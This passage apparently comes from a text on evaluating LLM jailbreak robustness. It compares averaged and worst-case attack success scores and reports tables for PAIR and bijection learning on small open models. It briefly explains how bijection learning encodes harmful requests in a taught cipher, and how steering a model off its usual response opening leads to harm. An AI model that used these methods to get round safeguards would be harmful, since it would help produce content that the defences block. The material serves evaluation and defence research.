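Equal scores can also hide different problems. M1's 0.50 at e = 0.2 comes mostly from one attack that its developer might be able to block, whereas M4 fails half the time against every attack. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, find a similar ambiguity within a single prompt. They take the 100 most likely openings of a model's response, each a single word or word fragment, then sample 100 continuations of each and count how many are harmful. They report the average harm rate weighted by how often the model uses each opening, the unweighted average, and the share of openings that lead to harm at least half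 the time.

Suppose two models each give a harmful response 10 percent of the time. The first has one harmful opening, which it uses 10 percent of the time, and 99 safe ones. The second uses one safe opening 90 percent of the time, and its other 99 openings always lead to harm. The average is 10 percent for both models if each opening is weighted by how often it is used, but the unweighted average is 1 percent for the first and 99 percent for the second. The first model's developer could suppress the one harmful opening, while an attacker who pushes the second model off its usual opening will always succeed. Zhou and Wang also found that the strongest attack on an undefended model was not always the strongest after a defence had steered the model away from risky openings.

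Evaluators can avoid much of this by publishing several scores side by side. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, recommend three for any attack with adjustable settings: the success rate of its best version, the average over versions, and the share of requests that at least one version breaks. They tested nine versions of PAIR and 36 of bijection learning, which teaches a model a secret code and then sends it a harmful request in that code. The targets were small open models:

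| Attack and model | Best version | Average version | At least one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

The last column is higher partly because the attacker gets nine or 36 tries at each request. Maple and colleagues also propose a summary number, the gap between the best and average versions divided by the best. For bijection learning, it is similar on Mistral (0.80) and Llama (0.84), although the best version succeeds 81 percent of the time on Mistral and 17 percent on Llama. The number also depends on which versions a tester includes. Six of the 36 versions leave every letter unchanged, so they send the request as plain text. On Mistral, those six succeed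 66 percent of the time on average, and a tester who ran only them would get 0.19 instead of 0.80.

Xu and colleagues score each attack on five dimensions: its success rate, its stability over repeated trials, how well it transfers to other models, how deeply it disrupts the target and how much it costs to run.

Readers can calculate the contaminated score for any e from the average and worst-attacker scores. For regret or a tail average, they need the success rate of every attacker, so publishing the full payoff table lets them calculate the widest range of measures. A buyer choosing between M1 (0.4 on average, 0.9 against the worst attacker) and M4 (0.5 on both) still has to decide how to weight the two scores, but may know more than the evaluator about the likely attackers.
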